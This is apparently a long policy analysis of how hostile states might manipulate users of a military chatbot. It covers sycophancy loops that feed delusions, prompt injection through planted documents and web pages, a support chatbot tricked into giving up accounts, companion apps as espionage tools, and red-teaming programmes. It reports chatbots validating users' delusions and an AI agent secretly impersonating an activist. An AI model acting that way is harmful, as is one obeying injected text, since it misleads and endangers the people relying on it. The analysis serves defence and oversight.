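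The payment and feedback in the Wharton study reduced the effect of wrong advice, though people still accepted more than half of it. A military version could insert false statements into practice summaries and immediately tell staff which ones they missed. Real contracts don't provide such quick feedback, but nobody has shown that the improvement would carry over to real work.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such methods reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. However, people still deferred a great deal to the AI in Holbrook's own study, where they committed to an answer before the robot gave its view, and in the Wharton study, where they could choose whether to open the chatbot.

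General courses on AI may be less useful than practice at catching errors. Burke says most users have no formal training and proposes optional courses, with promotion points for junior troops who take them. This is cheap and probably worth trying. But in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, so a short course could conceivably make beginners more trusting. The benefits of training may also fade. Shaw and Nave cite research which found that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopies can become worse at diagnosis without it. Staff who learn to check a chatbot's work may also need regular practice at doing that work themselves.

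## Whether a chatbot could bring on delusions in chosen people

Some people have lost touch with reality after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. This is called AI-induced psychosis, though the term is not a clinical diagnosis. Psychosis is a state in which someone can't reliably tell what is real, and a delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite evidence against it. Most reported cases involve delusions rather than hallucinations or disordered thought, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). In *Manipulating Minds*, a 2025 RAND report, Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer ask whether a hostile state could cause such episodes on purpose.

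### RAND's cases and scenarios

RAND found 49 documented cases, and about half of the people had earlier mental health conditions, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. The summary of *Manipulating Minds* puts the share at "most", probably because it also counts people who already had delusions. A minority may have had no earlier problems. The summary describes the evidence as sparse and uneven, and the 49 cases don't show how common such cases are, because nobody knows how many others went unreported.

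The report examines three kinds of scenario. In "epistemic drift", ordinary chatbot use reinforces delusions without anyone intending it. In weaponisation, an adversary does this deliberately. In the third, a future AI as capable as people at most intellectual work turns against its users for its own reasons, without a hostile state's involvement.

An attempt to cause delusions with AI could affect a whole population or a few people. In RAND's most extreme example, as reported by HSToday, one group is so deluded that it sets out to destroy another, as in the Rwandan genocide. RAND thinks a small rise in suicides and violent crime is more likely. The targeted version is a campaign against a single intelligence officer that combines social isolation, conspiracy theories in the officer's social media feed, subtle propaganda and increasingly heavy use of AI. The chatbot is only one part of that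 campaign, and an attacker who controlled only GenAI.mil could not supply the rest.

Treyger and colleagues find that four kinds of constraint limit the harm across these scenarios:

- **Technological and practical.** Kiplinger reports that leading AI companies would probably spot a campaign on their systems quickly. It is also hard to turn a belief into an action. People with these delusions more often stop taking medication or withdraw from others than become violent.
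- **Biopsychological.** Many people are unlikely to develop delusions however long they talk to a chatbot.
- **Market-based.** Developers have commercial reasons to stop their products from harming customers. The market also pushes the other way, because RAND notes that training chatbots to keep users engaged can reward conspiratorial conversations.
- **Strategic.** A state has to decide whether an unpredictable delusion in someone else's officer is worth the risk of getting caught.

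The report concludes that epistemic drift will probably stay limited in scale and will not be concentrated among people who can affect national security. It ranks deliberate attacks on particular people or small groups whose impaired judgement could disrupt security work as the most worrying harm, but does not predict that they will happen. Kiplinger states that China or Russia "will" weaponise AI in this way, whereas RAND's summary describes what they could do.

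### How a conversation could feed a delusion

RAND's leading explanation is a loop between a sycophantic model and a vulnerable user. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, set out how it could work. (A *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.)

Suppose an intelligence analyst tells a chatbot that the team went to lunch without inviting them, and that it felt intentional. The belief is still weak, and a friend might end it by pointing out that people forget. But developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. A sycophantic chatbot therefore tells the analyst they are right to be concerned and suggests why colleagues might exclude someone. The analyst takes this as the opinion of a well-informed outsider, although much of it restates their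 own suspicion.

The analyst sounds more certain in the next message. The software feeds the earlier conversation back to the model, so the model replies to a record in which both sides have treated the exclusion as real, and each turn makes it easier for both to do so again. If the analyst also begins to avoid the team, he or she loses contact with the people most likely to object.

HSToday describes an extreme case from Connecticut. A 56-year-old man with a history of alcoholism and other mental health problems came to believe that his mother was poisoning him through his car's air conditioning. ChatGPT's replies supported this belief and called his vigilance "fully justified". In August 2025 he killed his mother and himself.

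### What the simulations show

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot. The simulated users began with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbots had one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each of the 300 conversations began with the missed lunch and ran for ten turns. A third copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

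Paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other's next message. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. If both are in rating points, an extra point of paranoia from the user comes back after one exchange as

0.45 × 0.37 ≈ 0.17 points.

That echo alone would die out quickly. For paranoia to keep growing, each side must also carry over a good deal from its own earlier messages.

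*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found something similar in delusional conversations between people and chatbots. People influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier text on its later text. If so, starting a new conversation should help, unless the chatbot's memory brings the old material back.

Careful reasoning may not protect someone from a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user could spiral into false certainty. This could happen even when the chatbot made no false claims, or when the user knew that it might be sycophantic. The logistics officer who saw only a supplier's on-time deliveries was in much the same position.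 But becoming too sure of a supplier is not psychosis, and a model of rational belief leaves out most of what goes wrong in a psychotic illness.

The largest simulation suggests that the loop depends on the user. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, generated 3,500 conversations of 34 turns each, using simulated users that imitated real people's Reddit posts. Some of those people had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and the others had never joined a mental health forum. A program scored how closely the language resembled posts from the forums on such experiences. Scores rose steadily for simulated users based on the first group, but stayed level or fell for the rest. When the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies based on the current score, scores rose much less.

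This fits the idea that chatbots amplify delusions more than they create them, but the measure is rough. Some of the forums were about daydreaming or feeling detached from oneself, which are not delusions. Each simulated user was also a language model imitating five posts, and such a model may drift towards those posts whatever the chatbot writes.

These simulated users couldn't lose sleep, miss work, call a sister, or get bored and stop chatting. Simulations can show that chatbots produce text that would feed a delusion, but not how often a person would come to believe it. No ethics board would let researchers test that by trying to make healthy people psychotic.

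### Evidence from patients

The best clinical evidence comes from *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson and colleagues searched health records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT", then read the notes of patients with psychosis. They found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use among 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

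Of those 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. The share was 29% among 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 18% among 17 patients whose chatbot use seemed neutral. With so few patients, the 61% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

A first episode does not mean that the chatbot caused the illness. The researchers judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, become the subject of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in only three. One case fitted no category. With 17 first episodes and 18 amplified cases, at least seven of the 28 patients were in both groups. Their illness was new, but it had begun before the chatbot made it worse. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in this early stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

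The true number of cases could be much higher, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots and many cases may go unrecorded. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean review of the evidence, adds that patients in a first episode often have longer initial interviews, which give their doctors more chance to note chatbot use. That could account for part of the 61%.

Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. The months after the release made up a little under 60% of the study period but contained 86% of the cases. However, chatbot use was also growing quickly, so the timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible.

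Lee also describes a study of 185 people's reports of harm from chatbots, 102 of which involved delusional beliefs. Nearly half of those 102 concerned a belief that the AI was conscious. About 16% of the people had used the chatbot for work or study, compared with 20% who wanted companionship, so using a chatbot for work doesn't rule out harm. These people chose to report their experiences, and nobody verified what they said.

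### Cause and earlier illness

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the link between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem in the university's article *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. A person who is becoming ill may sleep less, see fewer people and spend all night typing. Heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom, a trigger, something that makes the illness worse, or more than one of these at different times.

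Doctors usually first see the patient after the heavy chatbot use and the delusions have begun, so they may not be able to tell whether the patient already had an undiagnosed illness. Pierre, Gaeta, Sarma and colleagues (2025) published a case of new psychosis during heavy chatbot use, but they discuss sleep loss, stress, stimulants and family history as possible contributors.

This affects security cases, such as that of the man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had told a chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. HSToday calls him a perfect example of AI-induced psychosis. But he was already isolated, and the exchange doesn't show whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

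Researchers could use dated chat logs to check whether a belief appeared before the chatbot encouraged it. UCSF and Stanford University are studying logs for this purpose. But even a complete log would not show what the person was thinking before the first message.

### How many cases among three million staff

RAND's range for the United States runs from dozens to several thousand cases a year. The Pentagon's workforce of about 3 million is roughly 0.9% of the US population. If its members face the same risk as everyone else, the number of cases among them is

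workforce cases = national cases × 0.009.

Taking "dozens" as 50 and "several thousand" as 5,000 gives

50 × 0.009 = 0.45 and 5,000 × 0.009 = 45.

So the department could expect anything from one case every two years to about 45 a year. Most would be in posts where the delusion mainly harmed the person and their family. If 1% of staff (an invented figure) held posts where one person's delusion could damage national security, even 45 cases a year would include about one in such a post every two years. This supports Treyger and colleagues' view that accidental cases are unlikely to be concentrated in key posts.

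A different definition gives a very different number. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The same share of 3 million people would be 2,100. But OpenAI's figure counts possible signs in what people write, whatever the cause, so it includes people who were ill before they used a chatbot.

The workforce also differs from the public in ways that could lower or raise the number. Screening should lower it, because armed forces turn away many recruits with a history of serious mental illness, but screening can't exclude people who have not yet become ill. Rejecting everyone with an earlier psychotic episode would have prevented at most 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, though those patients may not be typical. Staff may also hide new symptoms because they fear losing a security clearance, which would leave some of them untreated.

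People in uniform are probably at higher risk because they are young. The Vanderbilt patients had a median age of 27.5 and about two thirds were men, which is similar to the enlisted ranks. The department's civilians and contractors are generally older. Stress could also raise the risk. University of Montreal researchers cited by Lee list loneliness, trauma, lack of sleep and long use alone at night among the risk factors, and a soldier on a difficult deployment might have all of them. But soldiers live and work close together, so somebody may notice a change sooner than they would in a person who lives alone.

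If screening halved the risk while age and stress together doubled it, the estimate would not change. Nobody has measured any of these effects in a military population, and they could easily move the estimate by a factor of two or three in either direction. The top of RAND's range is already a hundred times the bottom, so these adjustments matter less than finding out how common the problem is.

### What an attacker would still need

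A state that wanted to do this deliberately would not have to accept the average risk, since it could choose its targets. But the starting point is very low. Even 45 cases a year among 3 million people is a rate of 15 per million. Suppose an attacker picked 100 analysts and somehow made each of them 100 times as likely as average to develop delusions. The expected number of cases would be

100 × 100 × 0.000015 = 0.15 a year,

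or about one every seven years. To do much better, the attacker would have to find people who were already close to a first episode. Stolen conversations or medical records might help, but doctors find such people hard to identify even when they can examine them.

The attacker would also need long, private conversations. An officer who uses GenAI.mil to compare twelve suppliers gives the chatbot few chances to discuss whether colleagues are plotting. Ordinary covert persuasion achieved very little over eight weeks when users seldom raised the subject. Work conversations also leave records that the department could read. A chatbot used at home would offer much better opportunities. Kiplinger describes a fear that government staff will use a tainted Chinese model in their own time, which would bypass GenAI.mil.

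Then the model has to keep reinforcing the belief when it should direct the user to a friend or a doctor. Many public models don't reliably direct users to that kind of help. In a test reported by The Washington Times (2026), psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make. Every version they tried had a high rate of inappropriate replies, and the free version did worst.

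Models differ a lot, however. Tech Edition's *AI chatbots linked to rise in delusional thinking, report warns* says that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London compared GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, and that Grok gave some of the most troubling answers. Lee adds that some of the models became less safe as a delusional conversation went on, while others intervened more firmly. The versions of Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil may behave differently from those tested.

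An attacker who could rewrite the system prompt or the weights might remove this protection. A hidden passage in a supplier's report would do far less, because it normally affects only one conversation and the loop takes many conversations to develop. Bringing on a delusion therefore requires deeper and longer access than slanting a summary, and an attacker with that access could instead slant thousands of summaries.

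Even if an attacker managed to bring on a delusion, it might be of little use. The delusion would have to produce a particular action, and psychosis tends to make people's behaviour harder to predict. The most useful delusion would probably be RAND's hypothetical one, in which the target believes that the chatbot is sentient and must be listened to. Many of the people in the harm reports came to think that a chatbot was conscious, but a person can believe this without taking orders from it. An analyst who did start taking orders would still have to hide the change from colleagues, supervisors and family. If any of them noticed, the analyst would probably lose access to classified material, and the attacker would have removed one person from their job without gaining control of any decision.

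RAND recommends training in "cognitive resilience" for people in important posts who have no known history of psychosis, and exercises that test whether the government could detect such a campaign and identify who was behind it. It also recommends that doctors ask patients about heavy chatbot use. This last measure is inexpensive and would help a soldier who was becoming ill, whether or not a hostile state was involved.

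## Whether a hostile state would choose this route

A state that could slant a military chatbot's answers might still decide against it. It has easier ways to influence soldiers and analysts, and once inside a chatbot it might gain more from reading users' conversations than from changing its answers.

### The public record

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone hacking a military chatbot to manipulate its users. Two incidents from spring 2026 come closest.

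In one of them, which involved no hacking, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran, using intelligence on its manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts, and its answer wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. One source said the report "almost started a war".

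The case shows that one false answer can get very far in a real headquarters, at least when it is in a familiar format. An answer planted by an adversary might have got just as far, and the same check might have caught it.

In the other incident, which involved no military chatbot, pro-Iranian hackers took over the Instagram account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that they had persuaded Meta's customer-support chatbot to give them control of accounts, using a method that was circulating on Telegram. One video they posted used old recordings of "Hanoi Hannah", a Vietnam War propagandist, telling American soldiers to "leave a sinking ship", according to CP24's *Hackers breach senior U.S. Space Force official’s Instagram account* (2026). The posts were gone by 1 a.m. the next day. A Space Force spokesperson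 would not tell Air Force Times (2026) who was responsible, and nobody has publicly linked the hackers to the Iranian government.

The hackers deceived a chatbot in order to demoralise troops, but the troops never talked to it. FDD's *Pro-Iran Hackers Outsmart Meta AI Chatbot, Access High-Profile Accounts* (2026) points out that these posts were easy to recognise as out of character, but subtler ones might not be.

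In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported no direct attacks on leading models in 2025 by the government-backed and propaganda groups it follows. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's finding that adversaries were making more use of methods like prompt injection, though the two companies may be counting different attackers. Google supplies a model to GenAI.mil, so it benefits if people think such models are hard to attack.

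The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers were targeting the software around AI models rather than the models themselves. In March, for example, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to AI models, and planted code that steals passwords. They wanted money, but a state could use the same kind of access to reach the software that runs a chatbot.

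### How much the silence shows

The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, and only because four people talked to CNN, which published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) on 18 September. An actual attack would be harder to learn about, because the victim might never notice it, and a ministry that did notice would have good reasons not to let the attacker know.

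Suppose the victim has a one-half chance of noticing an attack, and an attack that someone notices has a one-fifth chance of becoming public. Each attack then has a 10% chance of becoming public. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that one attack had happened since GenAI.mil opened a year ago should respond to the silence by lowering that figure only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

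The lack of publicly known attacks is evidence against a large campaign, but much weaker evidence that nobody has tried. If each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that 30 separate attacks would all stay secret would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. These figures are invented, and attacks by one state would probably come to light together or not at all, but it is still reasonable to conclude that nobody is doing this constantly.

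### What states have shown they want

Chinese military thinkers write about "cognitive warfare", which means influencing how an enemy thinks instead of destroying its forces. In Small Wars Journal's *The Challenge of AI-Enhanced Cognitive Warfare* (2025), Douglas Wilbur, a former US Army information operations officer, says that China's armed forces are pursuing it aggressively and that the Communist Party increasingly treats the brain as a battlefield. Wilbur summarises Chinese doctrine without quoting it, and his most striking example, a faked video that drives a soldier to murder, is fictional. His examples also reach soldiers directly, through social media or a romantic chatbot, and none involves hijacking an army's own system.

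Chinese cyber forces have a doctrine of disabling an enemy's decision-making networks. Another article in Small Wars Journal argues that AI systems are such networks, so Chinese research into attacking them is "plausibly underway". This is only a guess, though a sensible one. Disabling a chatbot is also a different aim from keeping its users' trust in order to manipulate them.

Russia's record is more practical. The same article describes how the hacking group Sandworm, since the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015, has learned how its targets' systems work, broken into the software that manages them and changed how they operate. Tampering with a military chatbot would require similar patience, though Sandworm targeted machinery rather than people's beliefs. Russia also spreads a lot of propaganda, including through the Pravda network, which may be aimed at AI models.

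The best evidence about Iran comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to plan what they called "cognitive warfare", and one operation attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND. Such a claim could mislead a chatbot that searches the web, because it appears to come from a source analysts trust. Anthropic doesn't report that the operation was intended to mislead chatbots.

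Other governments have similar interests. HEAL Security's *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks* describes an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement, who used ChatGPT to plan and document covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign officials. Biddle's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reports that the United States wanted AI for propaganda overseas.

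All this shows that states want to manipulate people and are willing to use AI to do it, but nobody has published evidence of a state planning to do it through another country's military chatbot. The closest thing is a prediction by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief. Marine Corps Times reported that he told critics adversaries "will spend significant time and resources" on making prompt injection work against ChatGPT's agent.

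### Other ways to reach the same people

A state that wants to influence the logistics officer could simply write to them. North Korean hackers pose as recruiters, and the February report from Google Threat Intelligence Group describes how one group used Gemini to research defence companies, specific technical jobs and their salaries. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target would probably answer. In November 2025, the US Army's intelligence chief warned that foreign agents were approaching disaffected soldiers (Seck, 2025, *Foreign agents preying on disgruntled soldiers, Army intel chief warns*). The 43-day government shutdown had given those agents an opening.

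Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware, is even cheaper. Google saw one unidentified group use Gemini to look for email addresses and account details, then target the same accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. AI also lets attackers exchange several friendly messages with someone before sending anything harmful.

Stolen messages could contain secrets that a hostile state could use for blackmail. Anthropic found that Russian spies took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and copied conversations, but it does not report that they used them for blackmail.

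In the documented case most like a manipulative chatbot, the operators didn't need to hack a chatbot either. Anthropic linked them to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, rather than to a state. They had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. They also used nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

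The table compares these methods with the two ways of using a military chatbot. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Method | Cost | Reach | Deniability | If someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake recruiter or friend | Low, but takes time | One person at a time | Good | The state drops a false identity |
| Phishing | Low | Thousands | Good | The state tries again with new addresses |
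| Blackmail | High, because it needs a secret | One person | Poor once the victim talks | The state loses the source |
| Ordinary propaganda | Low | Millions in theory, often very few | Fair | Little changes |
| Planting pages or documents that a chatbot reads | Low | Whoever asks the right question | Good | The planted text stops working |
| Tampering with the chatbot itself | Very high | Potentially every user | Fair, since a break-in can leave traces | The state loses rare access |

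The best reason for a hostile state to choose a chatbot is its reach. Most of the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted had hardly any real audience. One commercial network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and almost nobody reacted to them. GenAI.mil already has a large audience made up of the people a hostile state would want to influence.

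But a state seldom needs to influence all 1.7 million of them. It may want only one contract or one set of plans. Unlike someone who hides a sentence in a document, a fake recruiter can approach the person who handles it, adjust to their replies and eventually ask for something.

### Why an intruder might keep quiet

An intruder with enough access to a military chatbot to change its answers could probably also read its users' questions. The intruder would learn from these what the army was planning and what its analysts did not know. Google's May report suggests that intruders could also use an organisation's own AI to find and collect its sensitive information, which would make a chatbot very useful for spying.

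Known state hackers seem to value this kind of access and to protect it. The Russian group that copied the officials' WhatsApp messages also attacked military intelligence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its software stopped WhatsApp from showing messages as read, so that the victims would not notice. The group could presumably have sent lies from those accounts, but Anthropic doesn't report that it did. In November 2025, Anthropic described another espionage campaign, suspected to be state-sponsored, in which Claude did most of the hacking of companies and government agencies. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* reports that a group linked to China spied on North American research institutions, including military ones, for several years.

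Slanting answers puts this access at risk, because every false answer is something that a user might check. Suppose an intruder who only reads conversations has a 2% chance of discovery each month, and one who also slants answers has a 10% chance. Their access lasts 50 months and 10 months on average. If reading is worth s per month and slanting adds m, slanting pays only when

10 × (s + m) > 50 × s, or m > 4s.

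With these invented figures, the slanted answers would have to be worth more than four times as much as the stolen information. False answers can also backfire, because a state that planted errors in a chatbot could not be sure where they would lead. China, for example, would hardly have wanted armed Americans to board one of its ships. RAND also listed the risk of getting caught as one constraint on deliberate attacks.

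Manipulation becomes more attractive just before a war. Access that might last another four years is worth much less if the defender is about to disconnect its networks, and causing one wrong decision about where to send fuel or ships could help the attacker more than everything it would have learned by spying. A state might therefore spy through a chatbot for years and start to manipulate its users only in the last week before a war, so years without manipulation would be poor evidence that the chatbot was safe.

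None of this deters an outside state that has no access to lose. A state that plants a web page about an obscure parts maker, or hides a passage in a supplier's report, learns nothing from the officer's questions, so it loses very little if someone finds the text. These attacks are weaker than tampering, but a cautious state has the least reason to avoid them.

### Chatbots on private phones

Soldiers and analysts also have their own phones, and an officer who finds GenAI.mil clumsy might paste a supplier comparison into a public chatbot at home. The department would have no log of that conversation, and none of GenAI.mil's protections would apply.

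Officials have even less control over companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or lover. A hostile state could publish one itself, write the system prompt, choose the model and store the conversations, so it would control the answers without hacking anything. It would still have to get its targets to download the app, and it would have to influence them without anyone noticing.

Guillory, Borsky and Guingrich argue that this influence would work through attachment. The more human a chatbot seems, the more its users tend to trust it, confide in it and let it persuade them, and the effect may be strongest in people who badly want company. They divide the process into six stages, called ATHENA: access, trust, hook, entice or enrage, normalise, and actions. An attempt on an intelligence analyst might begin with a free app that remembers small details about the analyst's life. The analyst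 comes to trust it, then to rely on it every evening. The app encourages a grudge against a supervisor until it seems reasonable, and the analyst leaks a document.

That example is invented, and so are those that Guillory and colleagues use to show the danger. In one, investigators vetting someone for a high-level clearance find that the person is in love with a companion bot, and have to decide whether this is a counterintelligence threat. They also list real cases in which people came to harm after getting attached to a chatbot, but attribute none of them to a foreign state. Nobody has tested whether a hostile service could take a chosen person through all six stages. Guillory and colleagues acknowledge that each stage can also happen in ordinary commercial use, so investigators who saw the early stages could not infer that a spy was behind them.

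A state that wanted only secrets could stop much earlier. *Chatbot Honeypot*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, argues that companion apps may appeal particularly to people with security clearances, because such people are strongly discouraged from discussing their work or its strain with anyone at home. Users already tell these apps things that would be useful for blackmail. The writer's own companion asked "So what do you do?" on its first morning, an ordinary question that a spy would also ask. The article found no sign that the most popular apps were exploiting anyone, and described imitations from unknown developers as a greater concern.

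There is better evidence that companion apps collect private information than that they can change anyone's loyalty. Wilbur cites Mozilla research which found that AI partner apps gather very sensitive information, sometimes including passwords and confidential details about work. He adds that many of the companies sell what they collect, so a state might be able to buy it. According to Anthropic, criminals have also used AI to help build fake dating apps, though to take money rather than secrets. There seems to be no public case of an intelligence service using a companion app to manipulate someone with a security clearance.

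Even a successful companion app would not show the logistics officer a false summary. It might reveal that the officer was in debt, resented a commander and had to decide on twelve contracts by Friday, and this information would be most useful to a human recruiter.

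## How defence organisations test and protect these systems

Defence organisations protect chatbots much as they protect their other computer systems, with security accreditation, test attacks, data controls and legal duties. They developed most of these methods to prevent leaks and intrusions. The methods therefore work better against someone who wants to copy the logistics officer's twelve supplier reports than against someone who wants to change what the officer concludes from them.

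### What Impact Level 5 covers

Before a new system goes live on a US defence network, an official reviews its security and decides whether to accept the risk that remains. For a cloud service at Impact Level 5, the review includes where the data is stored, who can log in, how well the service separates defence data from other customers' data, and what its logs record. The defence department takes the requirements, called controls, from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

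One control requires a system to check that its inputs are valid, and the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) gives character length, acceptable values and format as examples. Such checks have little to do with a chatbot's answers. A quarterly report from a supplier that is running late would pass them even if it contained false delivery dates or a hidden instruction, because it is an ordinary document of ordinary length.

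Impact Level 5 does not require anyone to judge what a model writes or how it affects readers. An official could still ask for evidence of either before authorising a chatbot, but may have little time to consider it. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets US defence policy, introduced mandatory timelines for officials who authorise cloud platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

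Accreditation makes break-ins harder, which also gives some protection against manipulation, because an intruder who can't reach the server can't edit the system prompt. But it doesn't prevent manipulation through a report that an officer uploads.

### Test attacks on battlefield AI

The Pentagon's best-known programme for attacking its own AI is SABER, run by DARPA, its agency for advanced research. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems in operation as "largely unknown". Researchers had shown since 2014 that they could fool AI by controlling its input, but mostly in simulations or tidy physical settings. Nobody had shown whether the attacks worked on a battlefield.

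Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages DARPA's SABER programme, said in the agency's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that there was no well-developed way to test AI systems already in the field. SABER is meant to build a red team that can do this, and to test systems repeatedly instead of certifying them once.

The programme lasts 24 months. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the team plans for four months, spends nine months on four exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, and repeats the process with drones. That leaves about two months to write up the tactics that worked.

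There seem to be no public results yet, because the contracts are recent. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the 24 months began with either contract, the ground-vehicle exercises will finish between March and June 2027.

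None of this tests a chatbot. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but was neglecting "classic machine learning", the older kind of AI that lets a vehicle steer across rough ground. It is reasonable for DARPA to leave language models to industry, but this relies on companies to look hard for faults in products they are trying to sell.

Bastian thinks testers concentrate too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with a vehicle's sensors, data or communications. The same argument applies to chatbots. A red team that only sent prompts to Gemini would not test the document library, the web search or the instructions that a colleague wrote for a shared assistant. DARPA (2025) told bidders that a reusable red-teaming toolkit was one of SABER's main products, so some of SABER's methods may also work on chatbots, although a technique for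 fooling a truck's camera probably won't.

### Red teaming of language models

Much less is public about how the Pentagon tests the language models it buys by attacking them. The evaluators described in the Anthropic court record do ordinary testing and don't try to make the model fail.

Under the fiscal 2026 act, the defense secretary must send Congress a certification before abolishing certain red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. This doesn't guarantee that those teams will run test attacks on GenAI.mil.

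The same act orders a new team from across the department to write a common framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives deadlines of June 2026 for setting up the team and June 2027 for the framework. By then GenAI.mil will have been running for 18 months. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for this part of the act, indicates that the framework will account for the risk of each use. This is a sensible way to share out scarce testers, but summarising supplier reports will probably count as low risk and so get less testing.

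Even a thorough red team could miss manipulation if it used the usual measure of success, which is whether a chatbot leaks a file or breaks one of its rules. Testers can see at once when either happens, but a slanted summary breaks no rule that software can check. To test for manipulation, a red team would have to hide text in one supplier's report to slant the chatbot's summary, give that summary to some officers and a clean one to others, and compare which contracts the two groups renewed. Persuasion researchers often run experiments like this, but there seems to be no public example of a defence red team doing so.

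### The Advana audit

Advana is a store of data from across the Department of War, covering subjects such as finance, logistics and readiness. In May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes (65.7 million gigabytes) from 437 other systems. In May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General reported on how well the department's chief AI office controlled the data coming in from the 387 systems that were not financial. These were the main findings:

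- The office had no data-sharing agreement with 78 of the 387 systems, or 20%. Such an agreement sets out who is responsible for making sure that the data arrives complete and accurate.
- Of 29 users with special powers over the connections or the processing of data, 26 had access forms that did not justify those powers. Signatures were missing from 23 forms, and 14 contractors' forms had passed their expiry dates, one as long ago as May 2019.
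- The office ran no general checks on whether incoming data was valid, although it did run them for financial systems.
- When a transfer failed, the software produced an error message but did not automatically send it to the people who owned the data.

Officials told the auditors that they had not thought the NIST controls applied to every source system, and that they were short of staff. Advana has to meet a version of the controls that dates from 2013, long before the department began using chatbots.

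The office agreed to fixes that satisfied the auditors for two of the twelve problems. In one reply, a senior official wrote that more than 10,000 users could manage Advana's connections and that there was a practical limit to how many the office could review. The auditors answered that they were asking only about the 29. The official cited the 10,000 figure in the office's defence, but it is probably the most alarming number in the audit for anyone worried about data poisoning.

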